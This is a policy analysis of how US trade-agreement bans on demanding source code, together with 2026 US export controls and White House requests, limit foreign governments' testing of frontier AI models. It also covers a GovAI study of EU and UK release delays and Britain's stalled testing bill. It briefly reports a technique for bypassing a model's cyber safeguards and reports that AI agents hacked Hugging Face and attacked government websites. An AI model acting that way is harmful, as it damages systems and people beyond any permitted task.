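Article 19.16 of USMCA, which Canada calls CUSMA, bars a member from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person or company from another member, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The Government of Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or producing a result, but the chapter does not define source code.

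The United States and Japan agreed on almost the same wording in October 2019, in Article 17 of the *Agreement between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019).

Malaysia signed a reciprocal trade agreement with Trump on 26 October 2025. Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from making American companies provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" (The American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025), but the United States made no matching promise.

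| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | US–Japan, Article 17 | US–Malaysia, Article 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | All three members | Both countries | Malaysia only |
| What a government may not demand | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Technology, production processes, source code or other proprietary knowledge |
| From whom | Software owners from another member | Software owners from the other country | American persons and companies |
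| As a condition of | Import, distribution, sale or use | Import, distribution, sale or use | Doing business in Malaysia |
| What regulators and courts may still demand | Code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or proceeding | Code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or proceeding | Code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or proceeding |
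| Security | Each government may take measures it considers necessary | Each government may take measures it considers necessary | Both sides recognise existing World Trade Organization (WTO) rights |

All three agreements exempt government purchasing. Malaysia's also exempts commercial contracts, software used in critical infrastructure, legally required changes to code, and rules that keep financial firms sound.

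The other nine partners are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Taiwan. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from a trade association for large American technology companies, shows that all ten agreements contain a similar ban and the same exception for specific investigations. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other.

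Britain, the EU, India and South Korea have looser frameworks with Washington, and CCIA lists no source code ban in any of them. South Korea, for example, promised to avoid discrimination and unnecessary barriers. But CCIA expects these frameworks to lead to binding agreements and suggests that the ten existing texts could serve as a template.

### The other digital terms

All ten partners also promised not to discriminate against American digital services. Malaysia obtained a footnote confirming its "right to regulate in the public interest", but the footnote belongs to the discrimination clause, not to the ban on demanding technology. Malaysia also agreed to:

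- impose no digital services tax that discriminates against American companies
- consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that endangers essential American interests
- stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6% of their local revenue into a domestic fund

Treating all developers equally would probably satisfy these promises. Ecuador's promise is harder to keep, because it agreed to avoid new barriers that "restrict" American service suppliers, regardless of how it treats other suppliers.

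Most of the partners agreed to accept American goods that meet American or international standards without testing them again. This could affect a robot that contains AI, but would not normally cover a model sold online. Many partners must also publish proposed regulations and invite comments from foreign companies, which would give American developers an early chance to oppose a law requiring AI testing.

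### Three possible testing laws

Suppose a middle power is considering three laws. One would require developers to let government testers use a frontier model through an interface before release. Another would let a regulator inspect a model's source code while investigating a particular incident. The last would require every developer to hand over its model's weights before selling it. Their likely fate under each agreement would be:

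| Law | USMCA and US–Japan | US–Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface before release | Probably compatible | Doubtful |
| Code inspection in a specific investigation | Compatible, with safeguards | Compatible, with safeguards |
| General duty to hand over weights | Probably compatible, but untested | Probably a breach |

**Use through an interface.** Testers who send questions to a model and read its answers see neither its source code nor an algorithm expressed in that code. Requiring a developer to give them this access should therefore comply with the USMCA and Japanese clauses, even if the developer has to remove the model's usual safeguards. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) points out that interfaces are themselves made of source code, which leaves some doubt, although a tester can use an interface without reading the code behind it. *AI Governance and the Future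 of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends that future agreements explicitly exclude interfaces from the ban.

Malaysia would have more trouble. An unreleased model could count as "a particular technology", and documents about its safeguards could count as "proprietary knowledge". The exception for regulators might not help, because it covers only source code and algorithms expressed in that code. A Malaysian regulator might therefore have a clearer right to read a model's code during an investigation than to ask the model questions before release. Malaysia could argue that the clause is meant to prevent forced technology transfer and that testers acquire no technology by using a model. However, the ban also covers providing access, which weakens that argument.

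All three agreements allow a regulator or court to demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. A scientific institute with no regulatory powers, such as AISI, might need a regulator to demand code on its behalf. Jones and colleagues also worry that the usual exceptions are too narrow for outside auditors.

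The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that the exception allows redress only after documented harm, and that a regulator may struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. The Canadian policy magazine Policy Options (2026) also says that a regulator can obtain code only after harm and a complaint.

The treaty wording is looser than that, because it mentions neither harm nor a complaint and includes inspections and examinations. Canada could argue that a scheduled examination of one named model is specific enough. The United States could reply that examining every model before release is a general condition of sale, which the clause forbids. No panel appears to have settled the question. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, found no completed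 panel report on any part of the digital chapter.

A trained AI model's weights are probably not source code in the ordinary sense of the term. A trained model consists of a small file that sets out how the model runs and a much larger file of weights, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*. Programmers do not write the weights, because computers produce them during training. An article in Lawfare contrasts source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which only machines read. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. Both works concern American free speech law, but the distinction between source code and weights also matters for trade law.

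It is harder to decide whether a model's weights are an "algorithm expressed in" source code. A trained model follows a defined sequence of steps, multiplying and adding numbers in a set order to produce an answer. The weights help determine the result of each step, so the whole model could reasonably count as an algorithm. But the source code expresses only the instructions to multiply and add, while the weights are in a separate file. On this reading, the clause protects the instructions but not the weights.

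American lawyers could reply that a treaty's purpose matters as well as its words, and that it would make little sense to protect a model's small source code file but not its valuable weights. Irion argues that the ordinary meaning of source code is broad enough to include code that machines generate. But weights are not written in a programming language, so the narrower reading, which excludes them, seems stronger.

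The industry's requests support the narrower reading. In November 2025, CCIA (2025) asked USTR to negotiate an AI annex to USMCA in which governments would promise not to require disclosure of weights before an AI product can be marketed. Companies would have less need for this promise if the existing clause clearly covered weights, though lobbyists sometimes ask governments to confirm what they think a treaty already means.

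Canada or Japan could therefore probably demand model weights without breaking its source code commitment, as long as it did not also demand the code that runs the model. Malaysia probably could not, because weights are valuable secrets that fit easily within "proprietary knowledge", and a requirement that applies to every developer is not a specific investigation.

The wording on conditions gives all these governments another possible defence. If a developer that refused access was fined but could keep selling its model, the government could argue that access was not a condition of sale. The United States would probably answer that a duty no seller can lawfully avoid is a condition in practice.

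### Security and public health

Even if a testing law broke the USMCA or Japanese clause, a government could invoke the security exception. Each agreement lets a government take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This wording leaves much of the judgment to that government, and the United States has long argued at the WTO that countries should decide such matters for themselves. A test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons or attack power grids would fit the exception well, unlike a test for bias in hiring software.

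Both agreements also incorporate general exceptions from the WTO's services treaty, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. That exception sets a stricter test, because a panel could ask whether a less restrictive rule would have worked. A government that could find the same danger through a model's interface would struggle to show that it needed the model's weights.

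Policy Options argues that these exceptions were not designed for AI, and recommends that Canada get written confirmation that they cover rules for high-risk systems. It also proposes letting labour and consumer regulators audit certain algorithms regularly. A similar exception for frontier models would remove most of the doubt about testing them before release.

### Trade secrets and audits

Companies want these clauses because some governments have used market access to obtain foreign technology. A government can demand source code as part of a product's registration or certification, then pass it to a local competitor. Secrecy is especially important for software. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that trade secret law has become the default protection for source code, partly because copyright and patents protect it poorly. Disclosing a model's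 weights is even more dangerous, because a competitor with a copy would avoid the cost of training.

CCIA says that American companies exported about $75 billion of digitally enabled services to Canada and Mexico in 2024, and that the rules support this trade. It also says there is no credible evidence that USMCA would prevent reasonable changes to American law.

Irion accepts that forced technology transfer is a real concern but notes that nobody accuses the EU, Japan, Britain or the United States of practising it. These governments include the clause in agreements with each other partly as a model for negotiations with other countries. Copyright and trade secret law already protect software within their borders, so the extra protection may hinder regulators more than it helps companies.

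Jones and colleagues make the main case for deeper access, which is that auditors can assess a system more thoroughly when they can see more of it. They argue that access to a model's inner workings and training records can reveal problems that auditors would miss by only questioning the model, and that a superficial audit may persuade the public to trust an unsafe product. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* argues that access to weights can help auditors find security flaws and dangerous behaviour.

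But auditors may need other kinds of access more than they need source code. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that reading code often reveals little, because many systems can be judged only by watching them in use. Government testers of frontier models have mostly relied on versions without safeguards, internal documents and technical help from developers. The USMCA and Japanese clauses leave most of that available, so the complaint that they block audits is weaker for frontier models than for conventional software, whose rules are in the code. The complaint is stronger against the broader ban in Malaysia's agreement, and it would be stronger in North America too if CCIA won the commitment it seeks on model weights.

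A testing law that left model weights on the developer's computers and punished leaks could still breach the Malaysian clause, but it would address the best argument for having such a clause.

### Washington's changes of position

The United States still supported a source code rule in WTO negotiations in 2022, according to Irion. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew support for that rule and for proposed rules on data flows and the location of servers. Tai wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The decision did not change the source code clauses in USMCA and the agreement with Japan, which also bind the United States.

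Since 2025 the Trump administration has returned to source code clauses, but in separate agreements where the clauses bind only the other country. This avoids Tai's concern about limiting Congress, since Malaysia's commitment, for example, does not restrict US law. The administration can also negotiate with each government separately, and tariffs give that government a reason to agree.

The USMCA clause could also change. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement's scheduled review could lead to its revision or phasing out. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend USMCA in its current form, which means annual reviews until 2036. The digital chapter remains binding in the meantime.

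Policy Options describes an AI annex that the United States "is proposing", but the proposal came from CCIA. By October, ICPA had found no published government text on weights. American politicians also disagree about what to ask for. In July, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, urged Greer to remove the source code protections altogether. They argued in a letter (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026) that the protections make it harder to regulate AI companies before harm occurs.

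Canada has little AI law to defend in these negotiations. Its last major AI bill died in January 2025, and a government consultation that ended in September 2026 covered labels for AI content, incident tracking and the monitoring of AI agents, but did not cover compulsory access to models. If Canada agreed now not to require access to model weights, it would constrain any future testing law before its parliament had debated one.

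### Enforcement and unilateral tariffs

If the United States believed a Canadian law broke Article 19.16, it could ask for consultations and then for an independent panel, where it would have to prove the breach. Canada could argue that weights are not source code or that it needed the tests for its security, and it could win. If Canada lost and did not comply or offer compensation, the United States could suspend trade benefits of equivalent value.

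Experts disagree about how well the dispute mechanism works. In Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2026* (2026), Maria Pagan calls it successful, while Barry Appleton writes about how to restore legal certainty when it "falters".

The agreement with Japan has no dispute procedure of its own, although USTR's *FACT SHEET on U.S.-Japan Digital Trade Agreement* calls its rules "enforceable". The United States could complain to Japan, open a Section 301 case or end the agreement with four months' notice. Japan could also end the agreement with the same notice, so the clause would not permanently prevent Japan from passing a testing law.

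Malaysia would have less protection in a dispute. If the United States believed Malaysia had broken its promise, it would have to consult Malaysia only "when practicable", and could then act under American law without going to a panel. The agreement also lets the United States impose new tariffs for "unfair trade practices" or national security, even if Malaysia keeps every promise. Malaysia's digital minister told parliament that the agreement was non-binding and left the country full autonomy, according to The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the text, which repeatedly says what Malaysia "shall" do, though either side can withdraw with 180 days' notice.

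Bangladesh explicitly agreed that, if consultations fail, the United States may penalize it by restoring the "reciprocal" tariff announced in April 2025. But that tariff relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so after the Supreme Court's ruling the United States would need another legal basis to restore it.

The United States can impose a unilateral tariff without proving that the other country has broken a treaty. An American statute may set conditions for the tariff, but American officials decide whether the foreign government's conduct meets them, and the tariff can cost far more than the disputed law. A trade agreement has given Canada only limited protection against such tariffs. Canada's provisional deal with Trump collapsed in August 2026, and Canada imposed tariffs on some American goods on 8 September.

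The same day, Trump adjusted his 50% tariffs on Canadian goods and announced import bans on certain alcoholic drinks, dairy products and vehicle products, according to ICPA. He used Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows tariffs and bans against countries that discriminate against American commerce and does not require a USTR investigation. The dispute was partly about Canadian culture and language rules, not AI testing. The customs instructions for the bans did not exempt goods that qualify under USMCA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Remarks to the USTR on the Operation of USMCA* criticised Canada's digital policies but also called earlier American tariffs on Canada and Mexico a "clear violation" of the agreement.

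## American control over foreign access to AI models

Besides imposing tariffs, the United States can cut foreigners off from American AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off worldwide. The department acted because of a suspected security flaw, not a foreign regulation.

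### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the cutoff, Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

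Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It would let developers ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners could receive the model well before the public, but a foreign government among them would still get it after American agencies did.

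Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Critics soon argued that the framework was compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a letter urging him to publish it. Foreign governments still cannot read the rules that affect when a company may share a model with them.

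### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, but its other top model, Mythos 5, was available only to approved partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The restriction included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown.

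The government did not publish its reasons. Press reports said an American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but outsiders cannot check the government's account. The model became unavailable three days after its release, although Anthropic said two governments, through the US government and AISI, had helped test its safeguards before launch.

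Commerce often sends private letters of this kind to stop shipments of chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says the method was familiar but the breadth of this order was unprecedented. The legal basis was also new in two ways, according to Mayer Brown:

- **Remote use as an export.** Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely was not one, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access.
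- **Every country at once.** One of the two legal provisions that Commerce cited deals with military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide. Unless a court rules that the order was unlawful, a later commerce secretary can try to impose the same controls again.

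### What foreign users lost

Access returned in stages, and American organisations came first.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | Approved partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved organisations |

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5. They could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models, so foreign businesses lost only the best tool for some tasks. Companies that had built products on Fable 5, such as Legion, suffered most.

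No foreign government appears to have kept access to either model. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5, and Anthropic described those that regained access as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees, who could apparently use Mythos 5 that week even though their own governments could not.

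Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. SC Magazine UK reports that Anthropic also introduced checks on users' nationality, and IT Pro reports that it offered the US government expanded early access to its models.

### Restrictions by request

The administration restricted another model that month without issuing an order. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only around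 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation understood that all of them were American.

OpenAI agreed to the limit but criticised it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including "global partners". It expected to release the model widely within weeks.

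September's request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold back new models from AISI also came from the National Cyber Director's office. A senior official said the administration wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", and described this as its policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The official's account could still be accurate if American agencies had already finished reviewing that model.

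The White House had reversed the request by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). By then Anthropic's approved American partners had been using Mythos 5.1 for 40 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. In September, Dacombe's *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (2026) had described the institute's access as a system of patronage that depended on American companies and, officials suspected, the US government.

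### Could Washington use access as retaliation?

None of these restrictions was a punishment for a foreign law, but the same methods could be used that way and would work much faster than tariffs. A Section 301 case takes months, whereas Lutnick's private letter took effect within hours. A request to a company is simpler still, because it needs no legal basis and gives courts nothing to strike down. Companies also have reasons to agree. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers want government contracts and good relations with American security agencies.

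Such a measure has also become easier to aim at one country. In June, Anthropic had to disconnect its American customers along with everyone else, so the order also hurt the United States. If the company can now check nationality reliably, Commerce could cut off users from a single country without affecting Americans.

The administration would still have good reasons to hesitate. Export control law concerns national security, so a letter that punished Canada for a safety test would be hard to defend in court. Cutting off an ally would cost American companies revenue and could permanently send customers to rivals. After the June cutoff, RUSI pointed to European plans for home-grown AI and to a group, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" British model. It also expected some countries to turn to open Chinese models, which Washington cannot switch off.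 The White House's AI Action Plan aims to prevent that shift.

A brief or partial restriction is therefore more plausible than a complete cutoff. The US government could delay access to a model for one country's testers or leave that country's companies off a list of trusted partners, citing security each time. The foreign government would struggle to prove that its law was the real reason.

### How often regulation has delayed models in Europe

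British ministers have cited the risk of losing access to models as a reason not to make testing compulsory. The best evidence so far on how regulation has affected access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

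| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, leaving three in neither group. The total of 68 seems to count a model twice if it was affected in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. On that basis, regulation was the main cause of delay or non-release in about 7.5% of 750 possible cases (375 models in two markets).

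Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than models limited to text. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to the EU's stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to AI.

The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model's release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

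Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the study reached the EU or Britain late. GovAI suggests that companies have built better compliance teams and have more to gain from selling everywhere, or that regulators have clarified the rules. During the same months, developers released several models only to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. GovAI concludes that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

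### What the study can and cannot settle

Companies rarely explain a delay in full, and blaming regulation may suit them better than admitting that a product was not ready. GovAI calls its judgements about causes tentative, and the study has not been formally peer reviewed. Its headline rates also combine short delays with models that never arrived, and give a minor update the same weight as a major new model. Some delays affect only one form of access. The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus applied to the web version, while developers in the EU could build on the model from the same day as Americans.

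Some accounts of the GovAI study have gone further than its results. Markeviciute wrote in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that EU rules were stalling AI adoption, but the study measured when models were released, not how many people used them. In the same article, John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, concluded more modestly that policymakers should treat possible delays as one factor when they design AI rules.

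Neither Britain nor the EU could compel a developer to hand over a model for testing during the period, so the study offers little direct evidence about mandatory access. The comparison with data protection is also imperfect, because a company that trained a model on personal data without a clear legal right cannot easily fix the problem afterwards, whereas a safety test can have a fixed deadline. However, vague rules seem to have caused some of the European delays, and a law that left the scope or length of testing open could cause similar delays.

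The study also covers two large markets, and a company that accepted European privacy law to reach the EU's customers might not do the same for Australia or Canada. Meta, even with that incentive, withheld or delayed roughly a quarter of its releases in the EU.

The claim that regulation reduces a country's access to models is therefore partly true. Data protection law has kept some models from Europeans, mostly temporarily and less often in recent years. But the June cutoff affected both countries with strict AI laws and countries with none, and Britain's purely voluntary system did not protect AISI in September. The EU's cybersecurity agency obtained Mythos 5 that same month, even though the EU had gained the power to demand models. A country that gave up its testing law would avoid any delays the law might cause, but the US government could still cut off its access.

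### American testing and the White House Accord

The administration has expanded its own checks on frontier models while opposing foreign regulation. According to AI Central, CAISI has testing agreements with five American developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But the June executive order gave security agencies the leading role, and CAISI's parent body, NIST, is only one of the bodies they consult. That could make cooperation harder for foreign scientists, who may lack clearance to see classified American tests.

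On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The original accord set no dates. In early December the White House announced that by 31 December each company would hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of the dated commitments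 involves a foreign government.

### Does American testing help foreign governments?

The June order gives foreign governments a precedent to cite. If Britain required 30 days of access, it would match the period Trump chose. A foreign law could also copy the order's promise to protect developers' secrets. American officials could reply that their system is voluntary, but that became less convincing after they ordered one company to stop serving foreigners and asked another to limit its launch. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order has built the "scaffolding" for a compulsory system.

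Foreign governments can also claim to be more open than the United States, since the EU's access powers are set out in a published law while the American threshold is secret. RUSI considers this contrast central. Foreign governments can also cite Anthropic, which said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Most foreign testing proposals ask for less than that, though Anthropic was writing about its own government.

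Washington can also argue that its own testing makes foreign tests unnecessary. The executive order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a foreign test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would not duplicate it, but might duplicate CAISI's work. Suppose American agencies and another country's testers each need 30 days. If they test at the same time, the developer waits 30 days. If the Americans insist on going first, as they did in September, the developer waits 60 days or launches late in that country. The foreign law would then get the blame for a delay that American policy partly caused.

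Export controls could create a more direct conflict. If Commerce again treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export, a developer would need an American licence before it could comply with a British or Australian order to provide access. Without one, it could obey the order and break American law, or refuse and pay a fine abroad. Most American companies would probably pay the fine, or leave the market if the fine was large. A testing body that relied on voluntary access would lose it in the same situation, as AISI did, but no company would face penalties in both countries and Washington would have no fine to protest.

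American testing has therefore strengthened middle powers' case for a testing law, but it has also made it easier for the US government to block their tests. A government that wants such a law could prepare for this by running its tests alongside CAISI's, accepting American results where they cover the same risks, and pausing its deadline while a company waits for an export licence. It would still need American permission to test an American model, at least whenever the Commerce Department required a licence.

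## Britain's dispute over compulsory testing of AI models

The Labour Party won Britain's 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026, its ministers had not introduced an AI bill. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds had also rejected compulsory testing, arguing in a BBC interview that Britain could lose access to frontier models. Ministers had given other reasons for the earlier delays, several of which had little to do with the US government.

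### Labour's promise of binding rules

Before Labour took office, Peter Kyle, then its science spokesman, said the party would require companies to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, test the models under independent oversight and protect them with tough information security, according to the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*. Companies would have had to report before a model existed, which is earlier than AISI's voluntary tests. Kyle also said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to a briefing for politicians by the campaign group ControlAI.

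Some Conservatives were open to legislation too. In 2024 Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported.

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the aim that July but included no AI bill. In November, Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would legislate within about a year to make the voluntary agreements binding and give AISI more independence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right* describes the bill then being prepared as an attempt to address frontier AI's risks to public safety while supporting growth. According to ControlAI,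 the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy it had commissioned, also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

Ministers missed their first opportunity to introduce the bill when they left it out of the King's Speech almost four months before Trump won the presidential election, so his victory cannot explain that omission.

### How the bill slipped

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a short bill requiring companies to hand over large AI models to AISI for testing. They had meant to publish it before Christmas, but Labour sources did not expect it before the summer. The newspaper attributed the delay to the government's wish to align itself with the Trump administration, and one source said Trump had left the bill's future uncertain.

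This is the most direct evidence that American opinion held back a British law on mandatory access. The anonymous sources said ministers wanted to please more than they feared punishment, since they did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Vance had spoken in Paris that month and Trump had signed his memorandum on foreign technology rules, but no American official appears to have publicly criticised the British bill.

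By June the explanation had changed, and the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. Copyright was a real difficulty, because the House of Lords had spent the spring trying to add protections for artists to a separate government bill on data. But adding it to a short safety bill meant the safety rules would have to wait until the bitter dispute over copyright was settled.

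Ministers also put growth first. MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, the week Washington paused its technology deal with Britain. AI minister Kanishka Narayan began his reply with plans for AI growth zones and more computing power for researchers (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025). Ministers had been emphasising growth for months, so the pause is unlikely to have prompted this. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies technology and society, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

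The American export controls of June 2026 gave MPs a new reason to worry about depending on the United States. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan at a hearing in July that the Americans had delayed British access to advanced models, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Byrne later cited that dependence as a reason to legislate, while Reynolds cited it as a reason not to.

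On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers under Keir Starmer had worked on compulsory tests of AI models before release, but that the work had lapsed. Andy Burnham had become prime minister that summer, and new prime ministers often drop their predecessors' unpublished bills. The lapse is therefore weak evidence of American pressure, even though the plan had come closer than any other to mandatory access.

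Meanwhile, on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had hacked the platform Hugging Face. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering "additional statutory requirements". Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covered pre-market evaluation and testing by regulators in its chapter on problems with existing protections.

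Onwurah's letter also points to a domestic explanation for the government's caution, its closeness to the companies. She called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. The appointment does not show that Anthropic opposed a testing law, but the leading developers could make their views known to the British government without the White House's help.

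### Narayan's case against a bill

At Labour's conference in the autumn of 2026, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

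Lawyers disputed this. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position, as Breese reports. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban. In the leading British case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

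Even if Narayan was right about the law, his answer did not address compulsory testing. A testing law would mainly cover models that companies train in the United States and sell in Britain, and British copyright law does little to control those models. By then AI agents had reportedly attacked or tried to attack government websites in Australia, Canada and the United States, and none of those agents needed a British data centre. In the remarks that Breese reports, Narayan did not mention American retaliation as a reason.

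### The amendment of October 2026

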